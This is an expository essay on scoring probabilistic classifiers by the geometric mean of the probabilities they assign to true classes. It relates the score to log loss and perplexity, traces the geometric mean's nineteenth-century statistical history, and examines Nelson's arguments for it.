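# Scoring Probabilistic Classifiers by the Geometric Mean of Their Assigned Probabilities

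## What the geometric mean of assigned probabilities measures

A probabilistic classifier assigns a probability to every possible class of a case, rather than naming a single class. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, mention applications to spam email, patient recovery, solar flares and credit approval. Once the outcomes are known, one way to measure how good the classifier's probabilities were is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the true classes. With N cases, this is the Nth root of the product of the N probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

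The geometric mean of assigned probabilities is very common in machine learning under other names. Engineers train most neural-network classifiers by minimising its negative logarithm, and its reciprocal is perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text.

### Five photographs

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into cat, dog and fox. For each photograph, it outputs three probabilities, one per class, that sum to 1. After it processes five photographs, someone who knows the animals supplies the true labels.

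| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | True class | Assigned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | cat | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | dog | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | cat | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | fox | 0.1 |

The assigned probability is the one the classifier gave to the true class. The other two numbers in each row play no further part in the score. Writing $p_{i,\text{true}}$ for the assigned probability in case $i$, the geometric mean score over $N$ cases is

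$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,\text{true}}\right)^{1/N}$$

*Assessing Probabilistic Inference by Comparing the Generalized Mean* (Nelson, 2017) proposes this formula as a measure of the average performance of a forecaster, human or machine. Kenric Nelson, an engineer who has argued for the score in several papers, calls it "Accuracy". The name can be confusing because in machine learning the word nearly always means classification accuracy, the share of cases in which the class the classifier rated most probable was the true one.

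For the photographs the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0216, and its fifth root is 0.464. The arithmetic mean of the same five numbers is 0.58.

If the photographs are independent, 0.0216 is the probability that the classifier gave to the whole list of true answers (cat, dog, cat, cat, fox), which statisticians call the likelihood. A classifier that gave the true class a probability of 0.464 every time would have the same likelihood, so the geometric mean measures how much probability, per case, the classifier placed on what happened. It is not the chance that the classifier's first choice is right, which here happened four times out of five.

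The geometric mean takes a root because the raw product of the probabilities shrinks with every case. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that the probability any model gives a text falls as the text gets longer, so comparing texts of different lengths requires a per-word measure. Words are not independent, but multiplying their probabilities is still valid because each word's probability is conditional on the words before it.

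### The same number as a log score and as a perplexity

Hardly anyone computes the score by multiplying. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of an Nth root is the logarithm divided by N, so

$$\ln G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,\text{true}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,\text{true}}\right)$$

The sum divided by N is the average log score. For the photographs the five natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.223, −0.511, −0.693 and −2.303. They add up to −3.835, the average is −0.767, and exp(−0.767) is 0.464 again. With logarithms to base 2 the average is −1.107, or 1.11 bits per case once the sign is reversed, and 2 to the power −1.107 gives the same 0.464. The base makes no difference as long as one undoes the logarithm with the base one started from. (The bits also have a reading as the length of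 a code, which comes from information theory.)

The log loss is the average log score with its sign reversed. The documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn describes it as the negative log-likelihood, and students of neural networks usually learn it as cross-entropy. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives a formula that multiplies the logarithm of each class's probability by that class's label and adds up the results. Since the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, only the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class remains.

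Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean score, which gives 2.15 for the animal classifier. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a toy language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in that language. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. For the text "red red red red blue", the product of its probabilities is 0.04096, the fifth root of that is 0.528, and the perplexity is 1.89. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it faced 1.89 equally likely options, compared with 2.15 for the animal classifier.

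The logarithms also show how much each case contributes to the score. The fox accounts for 2.303 of the total of 3.835, or 60% of the log loss, although it is one photograph in five. If the classifier had given the fox 0.01 instead of 0.1, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.464 to 0.293, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.58 to 0.562. Dividing one of five probabilities by ten divides their geometric mean by the fifth root of ten, about 1.58, whatever the other four are. With a thousand photographs, dividing one probability by ten would lower the geometric mean by about a quarter of one per cent. An assigned probability of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero however many cases there are.

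### What classification accuracy leaves out

Classifier B is a copy of the original classifier, A, except that on the fifth photograph it gives dog 0.79 and fox 0.01. Both name the same animal in every picture, so both have a classification accuracy of 0.8, but the geometric mean score is 0.464 for A and 0.293 for B. The difference matters only to someone who acts on the probabilities, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human, because B was more certain of a wrong answer.

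*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this comparison with two classes and with people instead of machines. Two workers get the same question wrong, one reporting a probability of 0.99 for the wrong answer and the other 0.6. They assign 0.01 and 0.4 to the right answer, so their log losses are 4.61 and 0.92, though each has made one error.

In the two-class case, Dimitriadis and colleagues note, the error rate depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls, so it cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side. They compared day-ahead solar flare forecasts from four institutions for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin had nearly the same error rate, at 27.3% and 27.5%. Dublin's average log loss was 0.587, equivalent to a geometric mean score of 0.556. The Korean log loss was infinite, and the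 geometric mean score therefore zero, because at least one forecast assigned zero probability to what then happened. The main dispute over this score is whether a single forecast should be able to reduce it to zero.

The same gap appears in a simulation in Nelson's *Reduced perplexity* (2016). He drew data from bell-shaped distributions and fitted a model with no tails, which gives probability zero to anything far enough from the centre. With four features, the model classified 75% of cases correctly, but its geometric mean score was zero.

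This is less stark in real networks. George, Barrera and Nelson (2020), in *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks*, scored two image classifiers, AlexNet and the later DenseNet, on German traffic signs (43 classes) and ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes). The perplexities below are the reciprocals of the classifiers' geometric means.

| Network and data | Classification accuracy | Geometric mean score | Perplexity |
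|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, traffic signs | 0.974 | 0.913 | 1.10 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.948 | 0.831 | 1.20 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.568 | 0.063 | 15.9 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.148 | 6.8 |

AlexNet ranked the right label first on more than half of the ImageNet pictures, yet the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right labels was 0.063. When it was wrong, it often gave the right label a very low probability. When George and colleagues replaced the network's probabilities with how often it had been right at similar probabilities, the score rose to 0.185, which suggests that overconfidence caused a good part of the shortfall.

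George and colleagues computed these figures after raising every assigned probability below 0.005 to 0.005, so that no single probability could reduce the score to zero. The choice of floor affects the score. For DenseNet on traffic signs, lowering the floor from 0.05 to zero reduced the geometric mean from 0.863 to 0.790. Published scores that use different floors are therefore not comparable. With 1,000 classes, a floor of 0.005 also makes the probabilities sum to at least 5, when they should sum to 1.

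### Baselines

A score of 0.464 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a classifier that assigns probability 1/K to each of K classes, so its geometric mean score is always 1/K. With three animal classes, that is 0.333. Classifier A scored higher, and classifier B scored lower, at 0.293, even though B identified four animals out of five correctly.

1/K is too low a baseline when some classes are common and others rare. A forecaster who knows only how often each class occurs can beat it by forecasting those frequencies every time. Three of the five photographs show cats, one a dog and one a fox, so this forecaster always answers 0.6, 0.2, 0.2. The product is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.00864, and the score is 0.387. Classifier A still beats this forecaster, but by a smaller margin than it beats 1/K.

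scikit-learn's *d2_log_loss_score* makes this comparison by returning the fraction of the baseline's log loss that the classifier removes. A perfect classifier gets 1, the constant forecast of the class proportions gets 0, and a classifier worse than that forecast gets a negative score. Classifier A gets 0.19 and B gets −0.29. The baseline has a slight advantage because it takes its class proportions from the test labels, which were not available when the classifier made its predictions. For this reason, Dimitriadis and colleagues, who use the same constant forecast as a reference point for other scores, label it "ex post". The advantage is negligible on a large test set but not on five photographs.

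An uninformed forecast on ImageNet would score 0.001 without the floor, but the floor raises its score to 0.005. AlexNet's 0.063 is therefore about thirteen times the relevant baseline, not sixty-three times.

### Choosing a scale

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log score. Because the exponential function is increasing, the two measures rank classifiers tested on the same cases in the same order. Log loss and perplexity also give this ranking, with lower values being better. George and colleagues make the corresponding point about training, that minimising cross-entropy and maximising the geometric mean are the same task.

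The equivalence holds only when the classifiers are scored on the same cases with the same set of classes. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two language models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. The equivalence also fails if one computes a geometric mean for each test set and then takes the plain average of those means. Suppose one classifier has geometric means of 0.9 and 0.1 on two test sets of equal size, and another has 0.4 on both. The first has the higher plain average, 0.5 to 0.4, but its geometric mean over all the cases is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3 and lower than the second's 0.4. Averaging the logarithms over all the cases before converting back avoids this problem.

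Software has to compute the geometric mean from logarithms when there are many cases. A thousand probabilities of 0.464 have a product of about 10<sup>−333</sup>, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer would round it to zero. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin keep language-model probabilities as logarithms throughout and convert them only for reporting.

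Nelson prefers to report the result on the probability scale. He objects that entropy and related measures separate the summary from the probabilities it summarises, whereas 0.464 can be compared directly with the 0.9 and the 0.1 it came from. That is a fair point, but the probability scale has two drawbacks. A number between 0 and 1 looks like a share of correct answers, yet AlexNet's geometric mean is 0.063 while its accuracy is 0.568. Equal steps on the scale also represent unequal changes, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the probability per case, a gain of one bit, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 gains 0.17 bits.

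The logarithm of the geometric mean score is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, which Valdenegro-Toro lists in his notes among the scores that reward the true probabilities. He also warns that metrics built from geometric means often fail to reward them, but he is referring to metrics that multiply several measures of quality together. In those metrics a zero in one measure makes the total look perfect, whereas in the geometric mean score a zero is the worst possible result.

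This arithmetic does not justify using the score. Three choices still need a reason. The first is multiplying the assigned probabilities instead of taking their ordinary average, which is 0.58. The second is using a logarithm instead of another function of the forecast, such as the squared distance in the Brier score. The third is counting only the probability given to the true class. On the fifth photograph, the classifier gave dog 0.7 and cat 0.2, and neither was correct. If it had given each of them 0.45, it would have been much less sure of a wrong answer, but its score would have been the same.

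## The geometric mean in nineteenth-century statistics

Economists and statisticians used the geometric mean long before anyone scored forecasts with it. Nelson cites Donald McAlister's *The Law of the Geometric Mean* (1879) to support the claim that probabilities are ratios and that their average must therefore be geometric. McAlister and his contemporaries had specific reasons for using the geometric mean to average prices, sensations and measurements.

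### Price changes

In *A Serious Fall in the Value of Gold Ascertained* (1863), the English economist William Stanley Jevons estimated how much value gold had lost after the mid-century gold discoveries. Britain was on the gold standard, so a fall in the value of gold would appear as a general rise in prices. Jevons measured this rise by taking the geometric mean of the price changes of separate commodities. According to a May 1863 review in *The Spectator*, he concluded that gold had lost at least 9 per cent of its value in twelve years, and possibly 15 per cent.

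John Maynard Keynes later quoted Jevons's reasoning in *A Treatise on Money* (1930). A change in gold affects all prices in the same ratio. If the other causes that disturb prices also act by ratios, their effects cancel in the geometric mean and leave the effect of gold. Each commodity's price ratio is $r_i = g \times d_i$, where $g$ is the common factor due to gold and $d_i$ is the disturbance peculiar to that commodity. The geometric mean of the ratios is $g$ times the geometric mean of the disturbances, which is 1 if a doubling is as common as a halving. For example, if gold raises all prices by 10% while a bad harvest doubles one price and a glut halves another, the observed ratios are 2.2 and 0.55. Their geometric mean is 1.1, the true effect of gold, and their arithmetic mean is 1.375.

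The case for the geometric mean depends on a factual assumption about how disturbances scatter. In an 1883 paper, the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth questioned Jevons's reasons for using it, and he was inclined to prefer the mode, the most frequent value. But he defended Jevons's choice to give every commodity equal weight, however much of it people traded. In a passage that Keynes quotes in *The Pure Theory of Money*, the first volume of the *Treatise*, Edgeworth compares the problem to telling the time of day from the shadows of waving trees. One needs several shadows because the trees move, but a broad beech works as well as a thin pine.

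The geometric mean has another advantage for prices, however the disturbances scatter. The statistician Udny Yule pointed out in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* (1911) that the ratio between two years' geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual commodities' price ratios, and that no other average has this property. The choice of base year therefore makes no difference.

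Computer scientists faced the same problem when they compared machines. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that the geometric mean is the correct way to average normalized benchmark results, which are running times divided by those of a reference machine. Suppose machine X takes 10 seconds on one program and 20 on another, and machine Y takes 20 and 10. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 with either reference, so the machines come out equal.

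Classifier scores share this property. Animal classifier A's geometric mean score is 1.58 times B's, and 1.58 is also the geometric mean of the ratios of A's probabilities to B's on the individual photographs, which are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. Dividing both classifiers' probabilities by those of any baseline leaves these ratios unchanged.

Consistency across baselines is not enough to justify an average, though. Suppose X takes 10 and 1,000 seconds on two programs and Y takes 20 and 500. The geometric mean of the ratios is again 1, but Y finishes both programs in 520 seconds and X needs 1,010. Someone who runs both programs cares about the total, because running times add up. Similarly, whether it makes sense to multiply probabilities depends on how they are used.

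### Tints, populations and giants

Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who worked on heredity and measurement, arrived at the geometric mean by considering perception. The German physicist Gustav Fechner had proposed that the strength of a sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios of stimulus feel like equal steps. *The Geometric Mean, in Vital and Social Statistics* (Galton, 1879) applied this to greys made by scattering white on a black ground. If Fechner is right, greys with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 parts of white look evenly spaced. Someone trying to match a grey with 8 parts is then as likely to pick 16 as 4, although the first error is 8 parts and the second only 4.

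Galton then reversed the argument. If two equally good judges look at one grey, and one puts it at 4 parts of white and the other at 16, the most reasonable conclusion is that it has 8, the geometric mean, rather than 10, the arithmetic mean. He extended the rule to judgements of weight, temperature, loudness, pitch and length, and then to social statistics, where he saw two common kinds of cause that act in proportion to size. One is ordinary growth, such as that of a population or the capital of a business. The other is surrounding conditions, such as a good season, which adds more to a large field's yield than to a small one's.

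Growth also supports the geometric mean, without any assumption about errors. A population that doubles in a century grows on average by about 0.7% a year, because the hundredth root of 2 is about 1.007. Dividing the 100% increase by a hundred years gives 1%, but 1% compounded for a century would multiply the population by 2.7.

Galton criticized the standard law of error, now called the normal distribution, which makes errors of equal size above and below the truth equally likely. He conceded that it worked well enough in practice for ordinary measurements but thought it absurd for large deviations. If a giant can be more than twice the average height, the symmetric law also allows for dwarfs "whose stature is less than nothing at all". For human height this objection matters only in principle, because the curve gives practically no probability to heights that far from the average. But for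 quantities that vary widely, such as the sizes of businesses, a symmetric law can put a good deal of probability below zero.

The evidence for Galton's premise about the senses was thin. In *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Karl Pearson reported testing himself with rods of three lengths, a case Galton had used, and finding that his judgement of the middle length followed the arithmetic mean. He also asked between 200 and 300 people to pick the tint midway between one with 1/10 black and one with 9/10 black. The geometric mean of those proportions is 3/10, but the respondents settled on about 7/10, and a second series of guesses confirmed this. Pearson added that people may have judged the white instead of the black, which would reconcile the result with Galton. Galton's own example was in parts of white. The geometric mean of the two proportions of white, 9/10 and 1/10, is 3/10, and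 a tint with 3/10 white has 7/10 black.

Galton thought that even Fechner had missed the statistical consequence of his law. In a letter of October 1879 to the physicist George Stokes, which Pearson printed in *Life and Letters*, he complained that Fechner "ignores his own law" by analysing his experiments with tables based on the arithmetic mean.

### McAlister's law of error

Galton asked McAlister, then a fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, to find the law of error that follows if the geometric mean is the best average. McAlister's paper comes after Galton's in the Royal Society's *Proceedings*. It considers a large number of measurements, which might be repeated approximations to one unknown quantity or measurements of the different members of a large class.

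His solution rests on one assumption, that the logarithms of the measurements follow the normal law. Under the normal law the arithmetic mean is the most probable value, so the arithmetic mean of the logarithms is the most probable value of the true logarithm. Taking the exponential turns that average into the geometric mean of the measurements, which is therefore the most probable value of the quantity itself. In modern notation, McAlister's curve for a measurement $x$ is

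$$y = \frac{h}{x\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-h^2\left(\ln (x/a)\right)^2}$$

where $a$ is the true value and $h$ is larger when the measurements are more precise. Statisticians now call this the lognormal distribution. A measurement is as likely to be more than twice $a$ as less than half of it, and none can be negative, which disposes of Galton's dwarfs.

"Most probable" here describes the true value, given the measurements. The most common single measurement is lower than $a$ because the curve has a long tail on the right. With $h = 1$, the peak is at 0.61 times $a$ and the arithmetic mean is at 1.28 times $a$. Half of all measurements fall below $a$, so in a large group the geometric mean is the middle value.

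Pearson noted that McAlister gave no numerical illustration of the lognormal curve, knew of no thorough test of it against real data, and feared that it would fail one. Yule wrote that the geometric mean had never come into general use as a representative average, partly because it was troublesome to compute but mainly because it was somewhat abstract. The lognormal curve has since become a standard model for incomes and many other skewed quantities.

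### Which average goes with which law

McAlister had found one law of error that suits one average. Keynes (1911) worked out the general relation in *The Principal Averages and the Laws of Error which Lead to Them*. He assumes that all possible true values are equally probable before any measurement, and that the measurements are independent. A law of error gives the probability of each measurement if a particular value is the true one. Keynes multiplies these probabilities together for each possible value, and the value with the largest product is the most probable. Which average of the measurements this is depends on the law of error.

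| Average | Simple law of error that makes it the most probable value | Equal errors above and below equally likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Probability falls with the square of the error (the normal law) | Yes |
| Median | Probability falls with the absolute size of the error | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Probability falls with the square of the logarithm of measurement over true value (McAlister's law) | No |
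| Harmonic mean | Probability falls with the squared error divided by the measurement | No |

Keynes proved that the normal law is the only symmetric law of error under which the arithmetic mean of the measurements is the most probable value, and that no symmetric law makes the geometric mean the most probable value. Anyone who uses the geometric mean because they consider it the most probable value must therefore assume that errors are asymmetric.

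The table below applies the procedure to Galton's two guesses, 4 and 16, and compares two candidates for the true value under two laws of error. The typical error is a factor of two in the McAlister row and 6 parts of white in the normal row. Each pair of numbers gives the relative probabilities of the two guesses, omitting factors common to both candidates.

| Law of error | If the true value is 8 | If the true value is 10 |
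|---|---|---|
| McAlister's | 0.607 × 0.607 = 0.368 | 0.417 × 0.795 = 0.332 |
| Normal | 0.801 × 0.411 = 0.329 | 0.607 × 0.607 = 0.368 |

The best estimate is 8 under McAlister's law and 10 under the normal law. Keynes's method multiplies the probabilities under both laws, even when the arithmetic mean is the right average of the guesses.

The logarithm is also only one possible scale. Keynes mentions the Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn, who in 1903 allowed any function of the measurements to follow the normal law. Keynes thought the main advantage of McAlister's and Kapteyn's methods was convenience, since statisticians could reuse results already worked out for the normal curve. McAlister's theorem therefore justifies the geometric mean only if errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, and that assumption needs support for each kind of quantity.

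### Do the 1879 papers support geometric averaging of forecasts?

Neither Galton nor McAlister discusses forecasts, and the condition in McAlister's theorem does not fit them well. The assigned probabilities in the animal example, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, belong to different photographs, some easier than others, so there is no single true value for them to scatter around.

McAlister's other case, the members of a large class, seems closer, since one could treat a classifier's assigned probabilities as a population and the geometric mean as its typical member. But a lognormal curve has no upper limit, and probabilities cannot exceed 1. A lognormal curve fitted to the five numbers above would put about a sixth of its probability above 1. Galton's complaint about the dwarfs was a similar objection to impossible values, but at the low end of the scale.

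Calling probabilities ratios does little to justify using the geometric mean, because not all ratios call for one. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 cases right on one test set and 50 of 100 on another, its overall accuracy is 0.7, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios. Pearson's tints suggest another difficulty. Assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3. The probabilities left for the wrong classes, 0.1 and 0.9, also have a geometric mean of 0.3, which would make the average assigned probability 0.7. The rule "average ratios geometrically" does not determine which answer is right.

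The idea of balance on a logarithmic scale does carry over. Just as guesses of 4 and 16 balance at 8, assigned probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 balance at 0.4. The reason for the guesses is an assumption about human eyesight, but for the probabilities it is arithmetic. A forecaster who assigned 0.2 and 0.8 to the two outcomes that occurred gave the pair a probability of 0.16, the same as a forecaster who assigned 0.4 to each.

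That product comes from the other part of the theory of errors, the step where Keynes multiplies probabilities before he knows which average will result. If classifiers replace his candidate true values and true labels replace his measurements, his product is the likelihood, and its Nth root is the geometric mean score. Keynes notes in a footnote that none of the factors can be zero, since a measurement that someone made cannot have been impossible. A classifier, however, can give probability zero to something that then happens.

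Forecast scoring grew out of this use of products and their logarithms. Claude Shannon based his 1948 theory of information on the average logarithm of probabilities. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good proposed paying forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome.

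## Whether the geometric mean is the right average for probabilities

Nelson's 2017 paper also contains a theorem of his own. It assumes nothing about how measurements scatter, so the objections to borrowing McAlister's law do not apply to it. Nelson concludes from the theorem that the geometric mean is the average of a set of probabilities, and he calls the usual assumption that "average" means the arithmetic mean incorrect for probabilities.

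### Nelson's theorem

Nelson's proof has four steps.

1. In each case the classifier receives a measurement $y$, such as the pixels of a photograph. Bayes' theorem combines the prior probability of each class with the probability of that measurement if the class is the true one. Writing $H_j$ for the hypothesis that the case belongs to class $j$,
$$p(H_j \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid H_j)\,p(H_j)}{\sum_k p(y \mid H_k)\,p(H_k)}$$
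2. If the N measurements are independent, the probability of a whole list of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers.
3. An average is a total normalized by the number of items that make it up. Normalizing a sum means dividing by N, and normalizing a product means taking the Nth root.
4. The total of the probabilities is their product, so their average is the geometric mean.

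The conclusion does not depend on Bayes' theorem. If a weather forecaster picks her N probabilities by instinct, one can still multiply them and take the Nth root to get their geometric mean. Bayes' theorem is relevant to whether 0.9 was a reasonable probability for the first photograph, but it does not determine how to average 0.9 with 0.1.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid when the cases are independent. Nelson points out that this differs from the familiar Bayesian calculation, in which several pieces of evidence bear on one question. Here there are N questions, and the product is the probability of all N answers together. Suppose, however, that five photographs are frames from one film of the same animal, and the classifier gives each frame a probability of 0.6 for cat. Multiplying gives 0.078 as the probability that all five show a cat. If the frames are nearly identical, the right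 figure is close to 0.6, because either all of them show a cat or none does.

The conclusion therefore comes from the definition of an average. Nelson's theorem opens with "Given a definition of the average as the normalization of a total", which doesn't specify which total to normalize. In *Reduced perplexity*, Nelson chooses the product, citing the principle of probability theory that "the total probability of a set of independent probabilities is their product", and asks why nobody teaches the Nth root of that product as the average.

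Textbooks, however, use "total probability" for a sum. By the law of total probability, if an event can come about in several ways, its probability is the sum of its probabilities under each way, weighted by how likely each way is. Suppose someone picks one of the five animal photographs at random and the classifier draws a label for it from its own probabilities. The chance that the label is right is one fifth of 0.9 plus one fifth of 0.8 and so on, which comes to 0.58, the arithmetic mean. Nelson's definition can therefore lead to the arithmetic mean if "total probability" has its textbook meaning.

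### What an average keeps the same

In 1929 the Italian geometer Oscar Chisini proposed a definition of the mean that makes this choice explicit. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had defined a mean in 1821 as any value between the smallest and the largest. As Iurato (2012) explains in *A note on Oscar Chisini mean value definition*, Chisini objected that such a value need not summarize anything about the phenomenon. For Chisini, a mean $m$ is the single value that can replace every item and leave a chosen quantity $F$ unchanged:

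$$F(m, m, \ldots, m) = F(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N)$$

One of his examples is the mean resistance of three electrical conductors. If the resistances are 2, 3 and 6 ohms, they add up to 11 ohms in series, so three equal conductors would need 3.67 ohms each to match. In parallel, their combined resistance is 1 ohm, the same as that of three 3-ohm conductors. The mean resistance is therefore 3.67 or 3 ohms, depending on the wiring. Vandeschrick (2017), in *La moyenne*, translates Chisini's conclusion that it makes no sense to speak of the mean of several quantities, only of their mean with respect to some other quantity that depends on them.

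Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, list the means that follow from different choices of $F$. Preserving a sum gives the arithmetic mean, preserving a product gives the geometric mean, and preserving a sum of inverses gives the harmonic mean. Each has a concrete meaning for assigned probabilities. Suppose again that someone labels the photographs by drawing at random from the classifier's probabilities.

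| Quantity to keep the same | Value for the five photographs | Mean that keeps it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that all five labels are right | 0.0216 | Geometric, 0.464 |
| Expected number of right labels | 2.9 | Arithmetic, 0.58 |
| Expected number of draws if one redraws each label until it is right | 16.03 | Harmonic, 0.312 |

A classifier that assigned 0.58 to every true class would also get 2.9 labels right on average, but its probability of getting all five right would be 0.066, three times too high. One that assigned 0.464 every time would have the right probability of getting all five but would get only 2.32 labels right on average. Nelson's theorem is correct if the aim is to preserve the joint probability, but it does not show that the arithmetic mean is incorrect, because the arithmetic mean preserves the expected number of correct labels under the same random labelling.

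Vandeschrick, a Belgian demographer, thinks Chisini left too much to the user, because the resulting mean depends on an arbitrary choice of what to preserve. He would instead preserve whatever the variable produces when applied to the things observed. For example, suppose a traveller changes €500 at 1.5 dollars per euro, €250 at 1.4 and €750 at 1.3. Applying the rates to the euros produces $2,075, so the average rate is 2,075 divided by 1,500, or about 1.383. The units show what to preserve, because multiplying euros by dollars per euro gives dollars. Probabilities have no units to guide this choice. A probability of 0.9 for a photograph's label can be read as adding 0.9 to the expected number of correct labels or as multiplying the joint probability by 0.9, and nothing in the number itself favours either reading.

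Nor do the usual mathematical requirements for an average settle it. In 1930 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently worked out what follows if a mean is continuous, increases with each item, ignores their order, returns $x$ when every item is $x$, and does not change when one replaces some of the items by their own mean. Any such average has the form

$$M = f^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\right)$$

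for some continuous, strictly increasing function $f$. One converts the items with $f$, takes their ordinary average and converts back. The arithmetic mean uses $f(x) = x$ and the geometric mean uses the logarithm. Singpurwalla and Lai remark that neither Kolmogorov nor Nagumo says much about what $f$ should be.

A further requirement, that the mean of the products of paired numbers equal the product of their means, does single out the geometric mean. This matters when a forecast has stages. The animal classifier's probability for fox on the fifth photograph, 0.1, is its probability that the animal is not a cat, 0.8, times its probability of a fox if it is not a cat, 0.125. The second photograph's 0.8 for dog splits in the same way into 0.85 and 0.941. The three cat photographs have no second stage, so their second factor is 1.

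| | Cat or not | Dog or fox | Product of the two | Score from the original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.813 | 0.594 | 0.58 |

The geometric mean scores for the stages of a question multiply to the score for the whole question, however we divide it. This is a better reason to use the geometric mean than the theorem, but it will only persuade people who want scores to break down this way.

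### Nelson's case against the arithmetic mean

Nelson's papers do not discuss Chisini, but they do answer the claim that the arithmetic mean has an equal right to be called the average. Nelson holds that it measures something else, the "Decisiveness" of the probabilities, which he relates to the cost of making decisions. He therefore keeps it as a second measure beside the geometric mean. Teachers of statistics support his complaint that people use the arithmetic mean out of habit. Graziani and Veronese (2009), in *How to compute a mean?*, trace several common mistakes to the belief that it is the only mean, and they recommend Chisini's definition as a remedy. But they advise looking at the problem before choosing a mean, which does not support making another mean the default.

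Nelson's main argument for the geometric mean is that probabilities are ratios and so belong on a multiplicative scale. *Coupled VAE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2019), which Nelson co-wrote, states more exactly that the geometric mean is the centre of a ratio of two independent random variables. This has some merit, because if two independent quantities come from the same distribution, their ratio is as likely to exceed 2 as to fall below one half, so the geometric mean, 1, is a natural centre.

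A probability is a different sort of ratio, a part divided by a whole that includes the part. Nelson's proof starts with Bayes' theorem, in which the numerator is one of the terms in the denominator, so the two are not independent and the ratio can never exceed 1.

Another of Nelson's arguments concerns the spread of a probability distribution rather than a list of forecasts. The geometric mean of the normal curve's height, with each height weighted by its own probability, equals the curve's height one standard deviation from its centre. The arithmetic mean equals the height at 0.83 standard deviations. The geometric mean also gives the height at one standard deviation for the exponential distribution, which makes it seem a natural choice for these two distributions. For curves with heavier tails, however, Nelson shows that a different power mean is needed to match the height at the corresponding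 point, so the result depends on the shape of the curve and is not a general law about probabilities.

The multiplicative scale makes most sense when someone will multiply the probabilities. Nelson, Scannell and Landau (2011), in *A Risk Profile for Information Fusion Algorithms*, studied systems that combine probabilities from several sources, and noted that the output of one may be the input to another. A classifier that assigns 0.001 instead of 0.01 to the true class looks only slightly worse on an arithmetic scale. But if a later stage multiplies that number by the probabilities from other sources, those sources need ten times as much evidence to overcome it. Here the product is the relevant total, so Chisini's definition again gives the geometric mean.

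### Power means and the number −2/3

To show how much the assigned probabilities vary, Nelson reports three averages from one family, the power means:

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,\text{true}}^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Power 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at power 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as $r$ approaches 0, because $p^r$ is then close to $1 + r\ln p$. He reports the mean with power −2/3, which he calls "Robustness", beside "Accuracy" and "Decisiveness". A lower power gives more weight to small probabilities, so Decisiveness is never below the geometric mean and Robustness is never above it. All three are equal when every assigned probability is the same. The table shows them for animal classifier A and for B, which differs only in giving the fox a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

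| | Decisiveness (power 1) | Geometric mean (power 0) | Robustness (power −2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.58 | 0.464 | 0.361 |
| Classifier B | 0.562 | 0.293 | 0.081 |

Changing that one probability cuts Robustness by a factor of more than four. Statisticians call a statistic robust when outliers have little effect on it, and in that sense the −2/3 mean is the least robust of the three. Nelson's label refers to the classifier, which scores high on Robustness when it avoids assigning very low probabilities to things that happen.

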